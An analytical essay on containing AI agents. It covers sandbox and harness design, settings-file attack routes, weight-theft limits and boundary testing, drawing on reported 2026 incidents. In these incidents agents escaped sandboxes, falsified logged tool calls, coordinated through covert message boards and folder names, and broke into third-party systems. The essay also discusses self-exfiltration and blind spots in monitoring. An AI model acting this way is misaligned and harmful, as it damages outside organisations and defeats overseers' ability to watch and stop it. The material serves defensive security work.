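An agent can still influence a monitor it can't write to. If the monitor is a language model, it may be misled by the agent's text that it reads. Anthropic also worries about the tools people use to investigate incidents, since those tools read the same material.

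A person's ability to stop an agent depends on how closely they are watching it. According to Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the general direction of the work instead of each step. Anthropic expects supervision to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

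### A log outside the sandbox still needs an honest harness

When the Managed Agents session log was in the same container as the code Claude wrote, that code could presumably have altered it. Anthropic now keeps the log outside the harness and the sandbox. The log is append-only, so the harness can add events but can't revise old ones.

Keeping the log as files beside the agent, as Codex CLI does, is simpler and good enough for a developer who mainly wants to resume earlier work. But the log is poor evidence of what the agent did unless the sandbox stops the agent's code from changing it.

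The July 2026 incident at OpenAI tested both kinds of record. Agents in a security evaluation escaped their sandboxes and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents could edit or delete log files inside their containers, but that these files were not the real record.

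An outside log stores whatever the harness sends it, and the harness relies on the results returned from the sandbox to record what happened there. An attacker who controls the harness or the component that runs the tool calls can therefore put false entries in the log. METR found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, because the agents could reach the component that ran the calls.

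METR noticed only small-scale falsification, though it couldn't rule out subtler cases. The preparations remained visible in the transcripts, and METR saw no evidence that any agent had changed earlier entries. The outside record was therefore better at preserving existing entries than at ensuring that new ones were true.

OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means only that no agent edited the stored log.

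A second record from a component the agent doesn't control makes a false log entry easier to detect. For example, a proxy outside the sandbox can log network traffic independently of the sandbox's own logs. The model's reasoning is also a useful record because it comes from the model server rather than the sandbox. OpenAI found that its models discussed their attempts at deception very openly in their reasoning.

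Even an accurate log can fail to reveal harm. Anthropic points out that if a prompt injection leads an agent to leak data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Partly for this reason, it prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay.

### Settings files and the next launch

As Anthropic warns, an agent that can write to Claude Code's settings can change the rules for the next launch, so it doesn't have to break the current boundary.

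For this reason, Claude Code's shell sandbox blocks writes to certain files even inside folders where commands can otherwise write. Anthropic's documentation, as of October 2026, lists four groups:

- In the project folder and the folders above it: Claude Code's settings files, its list of MCP servers, its folders of skills, agents, commands and hooks, and files it runs on its own, such as scheduled tasks.
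- In the project folder only: shell startup files, Git's configuration and hooks, and the `.vscode` and `.idea` folders, where code editors keep their settings.
- Files that would make Git treat the project folder itself as a repository's internal storage.
- In the home folder: most of Claude Code's own configuration folder, along with its main configuration file and stored credentials.

Users can't exempt individual paths from this list. They can only turn off file isolation altogether, and a project's own settings can't do that.

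The sandbox runtime for the whole Claude Code process blocks writes to a shorter list of files by default: Git's hooks and configuration, the list of MCP servers, custom commands and agents, and shell startup files. The harness runs inside this sandbox and still has to write to Claude Code's configuration folder. Tool-call isolation has an advantage here because the harness runs outside the sandbox and can save settings that sandboxed commands can't change. But Claude Code's file-editing tools are subject to the permission system rather than the sandbox, and that system has a separate list of protected paths.

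Files that don't exist yet are hard to protect. *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in Claude Code's Linux sandbox before version 2.1.2. The sandbox failed to protect one settings file if it was missing at startup, so code inside the sandbox could affect what ran on the host at the next launch. The sandbox now puts an empty, read-only file in place of a missing one while a command runs. If the session is killed before it removes the empty file, Claude Code can't save the user's choices there.

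The protected list also blocks some ordinary work. For instance, Git can't complete a merge that replaces a protected file. Claude may then offer to run the merge outside the sandbox.

### Project settings that took effect before consent

Claude Code also reads settings from the project, so that everyone on a team gets the same hooks and tools. Anyone who can add a file to the repository can therefore propose rules for everyone who opens it. Claude Code asks the user whether to trust a folder, but for a time some settings took effect before the user answered.

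*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the pair found for the security company Check Point. In the first, which they reported in July 2025, a project's hooks ran as soon as the user accepted the folder, even though the trust prompt implied that Claude Code would ask before running anything. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

In the second case, a project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers, which then started before the user could read the prompt. Anthropic made the servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version.

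The third flaw exposed the user's API key. A project could choose the server that received Claude Code's requests, and Claude Code sent requests containing the key before the user had decided whether to trust the folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu note that such a key can also give access to files that a whole team shares. Two months after their report, Anthropic fixed the flaw by blocking all network requests until the user consents.

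By Anthropic's own account, the hooks problem was slightly worse, because hooks ran before the prompt appeared. Anthropic's fix delays the project's configuration until the user consents. This is stronger than a clearer warning, which still depends on people reading it.

The same mistake affected another Claude Code setting, the permission mode. According to *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions before 2.1.53 read the permission mode from a project's settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. If a project selected the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code skipped the trust prompt as well. Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet. Builders presumably have to apply that advice again each time they add a setting.

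An outer boundary limits the damage from such flaws. If Claude Code runs in a container, a hook that starts too early still runs inside it, whereas with only the shell sandbox, the hook runs on the host with the user's full access.

A company can also set rules centrally, through device-management software or Anthropic's servers. For on-off settings, such as whether the sandbox is on, the company's value overrides any other. For lists, Claude Code combines entries from several sources, so a developer can add exceptions unless the company locks that list. Central rules protect a company better against a hostile repository than against its own developers. Since version 2.1.285, Claude Code has ignored project settings that loosen a sandbox the company requires, but it still accepts most exceptions from a developer's own settings.

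### The power to grant exceptions

When Claude Code's shell sandbox blocks a command and Claude asks to retry it outside the sandbox, the permission mode determines how the request is handled. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed" and decides. In auto mode, the retry depends on a decision from the classifier. If the user has turned off permission prompts, the retry normally runs without review.

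An earlier approval can also cover the retry. A user who has permanently allowed a download command, perhaps assuming it would stay in the sandbox, has also allowed it to run outside the sandbox.

Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn these retries back on after the user had turned them off. Even with the retries off, Anthropic lets commands on an exclusion list run outside the sandbox. If an excluded tool takes its instructions from a file in the project, Claude can control what the tool does outside the sandbox by editing that file.

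Cowork's first design had no component that could grant an exception, so neither a persuasive injected instruction nor a tired user could get the harness to run a command on the host. The disadvantage is that a legitimate task that needs something outside the machine can't get it unless the user connects another folder or service.

A harness outside the sandbox doesn't have to have this power. Cowork refused shell commands when the virtual machine failed, even with its loop on the host, whereas Claude Code by default runs them unsandboxed if its sandbox can't start. A builder can therefore keep the harness outside and still refuse all exceptions. That refusal is somewhat weaker than in Cowork's first design because it depends on the harness's code and settings remaining unchanged.

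### What a sealed machine hides

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explains that the isolation containing Claude also kept the security software out, so Cowork showed up in the EDR only as one opaque hypervisor process.

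As a workaround, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs after the fact, but it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. An exported log can help a company work out which files an agent deleted, but it arrives too late to stop the deletion. Compliance rules also require some companies to see what happens on every computer, and Anthropic advises other builders to plan early for discussions about this requirement.

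Security software inside the virtual machine could monitor more, but an agent that took control of the machine might be able to disable it. Software outside the machine is safer from the agent but mostly detects what crosses the boundary, such as network traffic and changes to shared folders. OpenAI's plan for its research systems combines sensors on the host machines with separate monitoring of the network and access permissions. This is easier for a company that owns all the machines than for a customer who installs somebody else's sealed product. Cowork's move to the cloud doesn't solve the customer's problem either, because the agent now runs on Anthropic's servers, where the customer's EDR isn't installed.

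### The monitors OpenAI wasn't running

Before the July 2026 incident, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning during many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

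This estimate may be somewhat generous. It describes OpenAI's system in August, and during its investigation OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitor's ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved. METR's investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so it doesn't provide an independent check. Still, the reasoning OpenAI published is so explicit about breaking into other systems that even a mediocre monitor would probably have flagged some of it.

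OpenAI had also left out Codex's auto-review mode, a safeguard that its customers get. In this mode, a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. OpenAI found in preliminary tests on records from the incident that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

The monitor was absent, and no agent had disabled it, so OpenAI had to extend monitoring coverage. Moving the monitor further from the sandbox would not have helped. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors during all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tool use. For its more capable Astra-class models, it requires them whenever the model runs with tools.

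Monitoring coverage doesn't help if people see a warning and carry on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and noticed forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

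OpenAI's new response rules address this second failure. The most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, by contrast, the run continued by default.

A second 30-minute target applies to notifying staff once a monitor has surfaced a problem, so nearly an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone meets the targets. A pause within an hour would still have been useful in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several of the company's systems, but a faster attack could finish before the pause. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

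The new 30-minute rule may not have stopped the June run, because it applies to the most severe alerts from reasoning monitors, and the June alert came from a network security tool. OpenAI says it is still developing the severity criteria, which will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

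To stop every affected run, a company has to know where each one is. By July 23, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of internal models behind the incident. They then found another version from the same family and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task.

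## Protecting the model's weights

A model's weights are files that stay on the developer's disks even after the developer shuts down every run of the model, and somebody could copy them. As Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out, a thief could run that copy on other hardware, where the developer's monitors and filters wouldn't apply. The developer also couldn't revoke the copy the way it could revoke a stolen credential, so the loss would be permanent.

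Where the harness runs has a large effect on credentials and logs but a much smaller one on weights. When an agent calls its model over a network, its sandbox contains no weights, whether the harness runs inside or outside it. The risk to the weights depends more on how close the sandbox is to the machines that store or run the model.

### How close an agent gets to the weights

Most agents belong to customers of a model provider, and the security of the model's weights does not depend on those customers' sandboxes. If one of these sandboxes failed completely, an attacker might get the customer's files and the key for the model server. The attacker could then use the model at the customer's expense, but only through the provider's safeguards and only until somebody cancelled the key.

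This is less clear when the provider also hosts the sandbox, as Anthropic does for Managed Agents. Code that escaped would then be on the provider's machines. It would still have to reach the systems that hold the weights, and how hard that is depends on an internal network that customers can't inspect.

A company can also download a model and run it on its own machines. Hugging Face did this when it investigated the July 2026 intrusion. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it used GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. The logs contained stolen credentials, which stayed on the company's systems because the model ran locally. An agent in this set-up may share a cluster or even a machine with its model, so its sandbox can be one of the barriers protecting the weights, although there is little reason to steal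 weights that anyone can download.

Such a company may still have reason to protect the weights. If it has trained the model further on private data, the adjusted weights exist nowhere else and may reveal some of that data. An agent that could write to the weights, or to the program that loads them, could also change the model for everyone who uses it. The company can keep the model server outside the sandbox, let the agent reach it only through its normal interface, and store the weights where the agent has no permission to write. If the harness runs outside the sandbox on the GPU machine that serves the model, as Ben Guo expects may someday make sense, an attacker who takes over the harness is already on the machine that holds the weights.

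The sandbox matters most at companies that develop frontier models, because their research agents often run on infrastructure owned by the company that stores the unreleased weights. The sandbox is one of several barriers between the agents and those weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that sandboxes for cybersecurity evaluations connect only to the model's API by default, with the API keys kept outside. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to follow this practice and says it does so internally. A research agent in such a sandbox has no more access to the weights than a customer's agent has, but if it escaped, it could reach the developer's own infrastructure.

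Anthropic now lists the risk of its own models "hacking out" of its systems alongside ordinary weight theft. Its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview includes self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out, as a pathway to harm. Outsiders have little information to judge this risk. US Representative Casar's office complains in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the company did not fully answer a question about which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

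A coding agent that works under a researcher's account may be able to open anything the researcher can. If that includes the storage for the model's weights, the agent doesn't need to escape its sandbox to reach them, so the sandbox offers little protection and the weights' security depends on the account's permissions.

### Storage, accounts and approvals

Anthropic's 2025 measures include restricted storage locations, encryption and a network divided into segments. If the weights are stored on a separate system from research work, an attacker who takes over a research machine still has to break into that system. Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key, but a server has to decrypt the weights to answer requests. Serving systems therefore also need to be isolated, and it seems wise never to run model-written code on the machine that serves the model.

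Each additional copy of the weights needs the same protection. When a partner company runs Anthropic's models on its own systems, Anthropic requires equivalent controls, including separation from other systems, code review by more than one person, and approval for access. Otherwise, the weights could be only as secure as the weakest partner's controls.

Reducing the number of accounts that can reach the weights also reduces the number of ways an attacker can get to them. Anthropic says it has cut the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that an account has all the time, even when it has no work to do there. An attacker who takes over such an account, or an agent that finds its credential, can use that access immediately.

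Anthropic introduced two-party control for employee access to model weights in 2025. Anyone who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second party's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This makes a single stolen account or deceived employee much less likely to expose the weights. The approver could become careless, as Claude Code users did with their permission prompts, but requests for weights should be rare enough to get proper attention.

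Requiring two people to approve access is harder when a program needs the weights, because a model server that restarts overnight has to load them without waiting for approval. The protection then depends on the code that server runs, and anyone who can change that code may be able to send the weights elsewhere.

Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. It also requires cryptographic signatures on changes, which make it harder to submit one under a false name. In 2025, it was using Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This is a reasonable way to catch an engineer's mistakes, but it is a weaker check on code that Claude wrote, because the reviewer may have the same blind spots or, in the worst case, the same aims. A human reviewer still seems worth the delay for code that guards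 the weights.

### What a limit on outgoing data achieves

Besides limiting where data can go, Anthropic restricts how much can leave the environments that hold weights, a measure it calls egress bandwidth control. Anthropic explains that this makes a model's size help the defender. Unlike a password, which fits in a single message, the weights of a large model take a long time to send through a low-bandwidth connection, and the unusual traffic may reveal the theft.

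The time needed to copy a model's weights is their total size divided by the rate at which data is allowed to leave. For example, a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. With a hypothetical limit of 20 gigabytes a day, copying it takes 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100 days.

That result depends heavily on its assumptions. Developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, with some loss of quality, and a thief might settle for such a smaller copy. The limit might also apply to each machine separately rather than to the whole site.

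| Assumptions | Days to copy |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 GB, with 20 GB a day for the whole site | 100 |
| A smaller copy at half a byte per weight (500 GB), same limit | 25 |
| 2,000 GB, with 20 GB a day for each of ten machines | 10 |
| The smaller copy and ten machines | 2.5 |

The calculation also leaves out legitimate traffic. If a popular model sends 100 million answers a day at two kilobytes each, the answers add up to 200 gigabytes a day. A limit loose enough to allow them could, in the worst case, let the full 2,000 gigabytes out in ten days. A tight limit is therefore most practical for storage systems and research clusters, which can do most of their work without sending much data out. Servers that answer customers need a separate route that carries only answers.

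A delay helps only if somebody notices the copying. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between May 26, when agents first got internet access through the internal package server, and July 19, when responders began stopping the evaluations. There was a short interruption in early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the server. In the illustration, 54 days is enough to copy 1,080 gigabytes, more than half of the model. This comparison is only about the time to detection, not what OpenAI's agents took, but it suggests that even a 100-day limit needs good monitoring.

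Such a limit gives smaller secrets almost no protection. OpenAI reports that its agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user's account. At 20 gigabytes a day, a file that size would take 53 minutes to send out. Training code, customer data and the keys that decrypt the weights therefore need other protections.

A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a disk that holds the weights. It also does not stop a model from running without permission on the developer's own machines, a risk that Anthropic's Mythos Preview report lists separately from self-exfiltration. An agent with enough access to computing power might not need to copy the weights anywhere.

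In 2025, Anthropic called its controls preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before somebody noticed. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. That could work for stored or unreleased models, but not for models that serve customers over the internet. By August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which leaves fewer routes to measure and limit.

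### Which thieves the standards cover

The standard reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five security levels. The report covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

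A talk published by FAR.AI, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, explains the scale in simpler terms. A company at level 1 can fend off amateurs, one at level 3 can handle organised cybercrime or insider threats, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. No company publishes its level, but the speaker's informed guess was that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3.

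Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, belongs to a separate scale despite the similar name. Its security standard aims to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and roughly ten other groups with state-level resources that can exploit previously unknown software flaws. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", Anthropic's term for people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

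Anthropic's 2025 list of attackers did not include its own models, yet a capable research agent resembles two of the groups the list excluded. It may be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and an internal agent that can use systems that process weights has the same access as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic excluded states and other well-resourced groups because it expected testing to confirm that its model would add little to the harm they could already do. That reason doesn't apply to a model that copies itself out and then runs with nobody in charge. A company that meets this standard may be well protected against ordinary thieves without knowing whether it is protected against its own agents.

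Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, partly because it considered Claude Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The security blog rud.is (2026) reports that cyber capability was the largest single reason for the changes in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, including those to the appendix on weight security.

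In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the next generation required a higher standard than Anthropic had at the time. The delay is more credible than a general promise to improve because it sets back Anthropic's own work. Amodei's statement is also an admission that the protections in place that autumn were not good enough for the model Anthropic planned to train.

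### OpenAI's measures after July 2026

OpenAI had to secure a model's weights after agents running on the model had already broken through their sandbox. According to its technical report, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the internal research models involved by July 23. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the incident and of models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) said in a July 28 update that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

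OpenAI then moved the saved versions of these models into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. The removal matters because restricting access to one copy doesn't protect another that a researcher left in a working folder. OpenAI also began "rekeying" the saved versions, which presumably means encrypting them again with new keys. This protects against someone who has stolen an old key but not the files, but not against someone who already has both.

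According to the technical report, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, but the incident did not affect customer data or the availability of OpenAI's products. The report does not say whether the agents reached any model weights.

In August, OpenAI said it was "further controlling access to model weights" across its research systems because of the incident and the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model. It didn't say who would lose access or who would approve requests. It also said that research clusters can now contact only a small set of approved destinations, if any, and that it monitors the approved connections for signs of data theft and unusual volumes. This monitoring can reveal a large copy in progress, but unlike a fixed cap, it doesn't slow the copy down while someone checks whether the alert is real.

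## Checking that the boundary holds

Between January and July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their models' hacking skills in sandboxes that should have had no internet access. Agents from both companies got online anyway and broke into other organisations' systems. The intended boundaries were reasonable, but nobody had confirmed that the actual boundaries matched them. A builder should check every route to the internet, every service that several sandboxes share, how strong the sandbox's isolation is, and whether anyone acts on warnings. All four can change during a run, so checking them only at the start isn't enough.

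### Try to connect from inside

After OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and describes three incidents across six of them. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The security company Irregular had built the test environments. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open.

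In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped only when it concluded that the target was real.

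Claude could get online in these runs without bypassing anything, because the network block was missing. The only substitute was a sentence in the prompt, which probably made things worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

The obvious check is to start a sandbox with the exact settings of the planned run and have an ordinary program inside it try to get out. The program should try site names, IP addresses, DNS lookups and every proxy or service the sandbox is allowed to use. Anthropic lists checking all internet paths beforehand as one measure that could have prevented the incidents. The test has to run where the agent will run, which in these incidents was Irregular's environment. It should also be repeated during the run, because a colleague's unrelated change can reopen a route. OpenAI is adding automated programs that regularly test its controls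 for this reason.

Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for testing the connection. With six such runs among 141,006, somebody who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing one. A targeted search does better, but only if it covers the right transcripts. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that its first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. A connection test in January might have found the fault without these searches.

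In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It now says that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that they acted recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. A more accurate prompt would therefore have been worthwhile, but it might not have stopped this attack. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

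Other developers had the same problem at the same testing company. OpenAI (2026) said in August that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let one of its models attack a real website whose name matched a fictional target. On August 5, Meta disclosed a case in which, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), its Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed organisation's systems after Irregular failed to block internet access. A source told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model also changed some of that company's internal systems. Irregular replied that the model had not escaped a sandbox, because the environment had allowed the connection, CyberInsider reports. A mistake by one testing company can affect several of the developers that hire it.

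Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did less damage and attacked nobody. The security firm Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills when it went online and fetched the answers from GitHub, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* says the model exploited a misconfigured sandbox, not a previously unknown software flaw. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to blame the model or the set-up. For the boundary to hold, the set-up needs fixing, because the next model may find the same opening.

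### List everything the sandboxes share

A connection test that tried only direct routes would have passed in many of OpenAI's sandboxes. OpenAI ran its agents' tool calls in a separate container for each run, and the containers in its hacking evaluation could reach only an internal package server. This server ran JFrog's Artifactory and could fetch packages from outside for a container.

OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

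| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May 12 | An agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator rights on the server |
| July 4 to 6 | The server failed under the agents' traffic, and OpenAI rebuilt it |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server and started a new message board |
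| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Agents took over an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed the incident |

The server became a way out because it could contact the internet and had flaws that let an agent choose where it connected. It also became a channel between runs because OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same login, which could both read from and write to the server. An agent could leave a file there that an agent in another run could find. A vulnerability scan would not have found this channel because it didn't depend on a flaw.

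In its first repair, OpenAI addressed the problems it had found by removing the shared login from new runs, blocking the vulnerable functions and restricting the requests agents could make. Less than two days after the rebuilt server started, agents got online again through a different flaw. They also found that they could still create folders on the server and put messages in the folder names. The builder should therefore repeat the whole check after a repair, because a test of only the repaired part would have passed in this case.

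The channel mattered because it made one agent's discovery available to all the others. On July 10, an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day, agents posted credentials for Hugging Face's own production systems. By July 13, agents looking for answers to the evaluation had run code on 41 of the company's dataset servers, gained full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories.

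The server also carried material from one run to later ones. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used it to regain administrator rights. In another case, agents got the server to store their own software image under a trusted name, so any sandbox that requested the trusted image could have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any sandbox did.

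Besides a package server, sandboxes may share a web cache, a DNS server, a store of software images or a memory folder. For each of these, somebody should check whether code in one sandbox can change anything that another sandbox can see, whether the service can contact the internet, and what remains when a run ends. Giving each run a read-only copy and deleting it afterwards removes most of the risk. The copies take more storage and somebody has to keep them up to date, but that seems worthwhile for agents with strong hacking skills. OpenAI went further and removed Artifactory from this research environment.

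Any third-party site that lets strangers post can connect two sandboxes that are both allowed to reach it. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI agents with supposedly controlled web access that spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis.

### Separate sandboxes, one inbox

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, extends the argument beyond research laboratories. Green points out that the agents in OpenAI's sandboxes left each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. Similarly, a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, needs a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on.

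In the passage that Willison quotes, Green asks the reader to imagine email, Slack or shared documents in place of the package server, and people's personal agents in place of the research runs. Each agent may have its own excellent sandbox, but its user wants it to read and send messages, so the boundary lets the worm in and out by design.

Ordinary agents might not cooperate this readily. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the incident had learned to use improvised channels during training because it was rewarded for doing so. Its agents were also working on the same set of tasks, so they had a reason to trust each other's notes. An agent that handles somebody's mail doesn't have that training or that reason to trust other agents. But a worm could use prompt injection, which doesn't require agents to be willing to cooperate. Green notes that OpenAI researchers have shown models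 passing on self-replicating injections, though he knew of none in the wild.

The argument seems right about what a sandbox can't do. A builder who runs many agents can test whether instructions spread between them by putting a harmless marked instruction in one agent's inbox and checking whether the marker turns up in another's. If it does, limiting what agents can send without approval, or how many recipients they can reach, would slow the spread even when some agents are fooled.

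### Tasks that can't be finished inside

OpenAI's agents were trying to solve ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. No model had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Agents probably worked longest on those tasks, and OpenAI found that longer work also made an agent more likely to join the board, so the 93% doesn't show that impossibility alone led them to join. But the same pattern appears elsewhere. The agents that wrote to the package server in early May needed files they couldn't reach. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude couldn't reach its fictional target, and in the January incident the model broke into other systems after it couldn't abort its task.

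Before a run, it is worth confirming that the agent can reach everything the task requires and has a way to report that it is stuck. Dropping every unsolved task would go too far, since one purpose of evaluating a new model is to find out whether it can solve them. A time limit on each attempt is a reasonable compromise, though the results will understate what a very persistent model can do.

Good tasks and instructions reduce how often an agent tests the boundary. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt, the standing instructions that customers' agents receive. OpenAI credits the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and the Codex harness in another, so it isn't clear which product the figure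 applies to.

Production safeguards don't replace a boundary, even if they cut the rate of compromise 100-fold. Suppose 10% of runs would compromise something under the research set-up, and the production harness cuts this to 0.1%. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one compromise is still 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the sandboxes share a channel, an agent that succeeds can pass its method to the others. Evaluations of a model's full hacking ability also leave out these safeguards on purpose, so the runs that caused the trouble didn't have them.

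Better training has the same limitation. Anthropic built a replica of a misconfigured exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. These were simulations, and the models said so before they acted, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. They are still far too high for a builder to leave a route open and rely on the model not to use it.

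### Test the wall with something that can attack it

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test of engineers' long-standing assumption that an ordinary virtual machine can contain almost any untrusted code. An engineer at the security company told an agent running on GPT 5.6-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security work, to escape a virtual machine and read a file on the host.

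The engineer counts three escapes. The first crashed the host before the agent could read the file. The engineer then installed the available updates, and the agent escaped through flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of Linux. After the engineer rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code, the agent escaped using several flaws that nobody had known about.

Parts of the set-up made the escapes easier. The agent started on the host, where it could inspect the configuration, and the host ran an older Linux release with some hardware protections switched off. The test also involved only one machine and one model, so it can't be used to estimate an escape rate. But the last escape is hard to attribute to the older software, because it used a flaw that nobody had found and that updates therefore couldn't fix.

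The agent in the test also attacked Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine. It crashed the host but did not escape, though Trail of Bits thinks it might have with more time. Schneier (2026) cited the test in September in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* under the verdict "It won't work", which is a little too sweeping given the Firecracker result. That result still favours small virtual machines with few features, and quick updates to the host. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July, when it required a micro-VM for every workload in the affected research environment.

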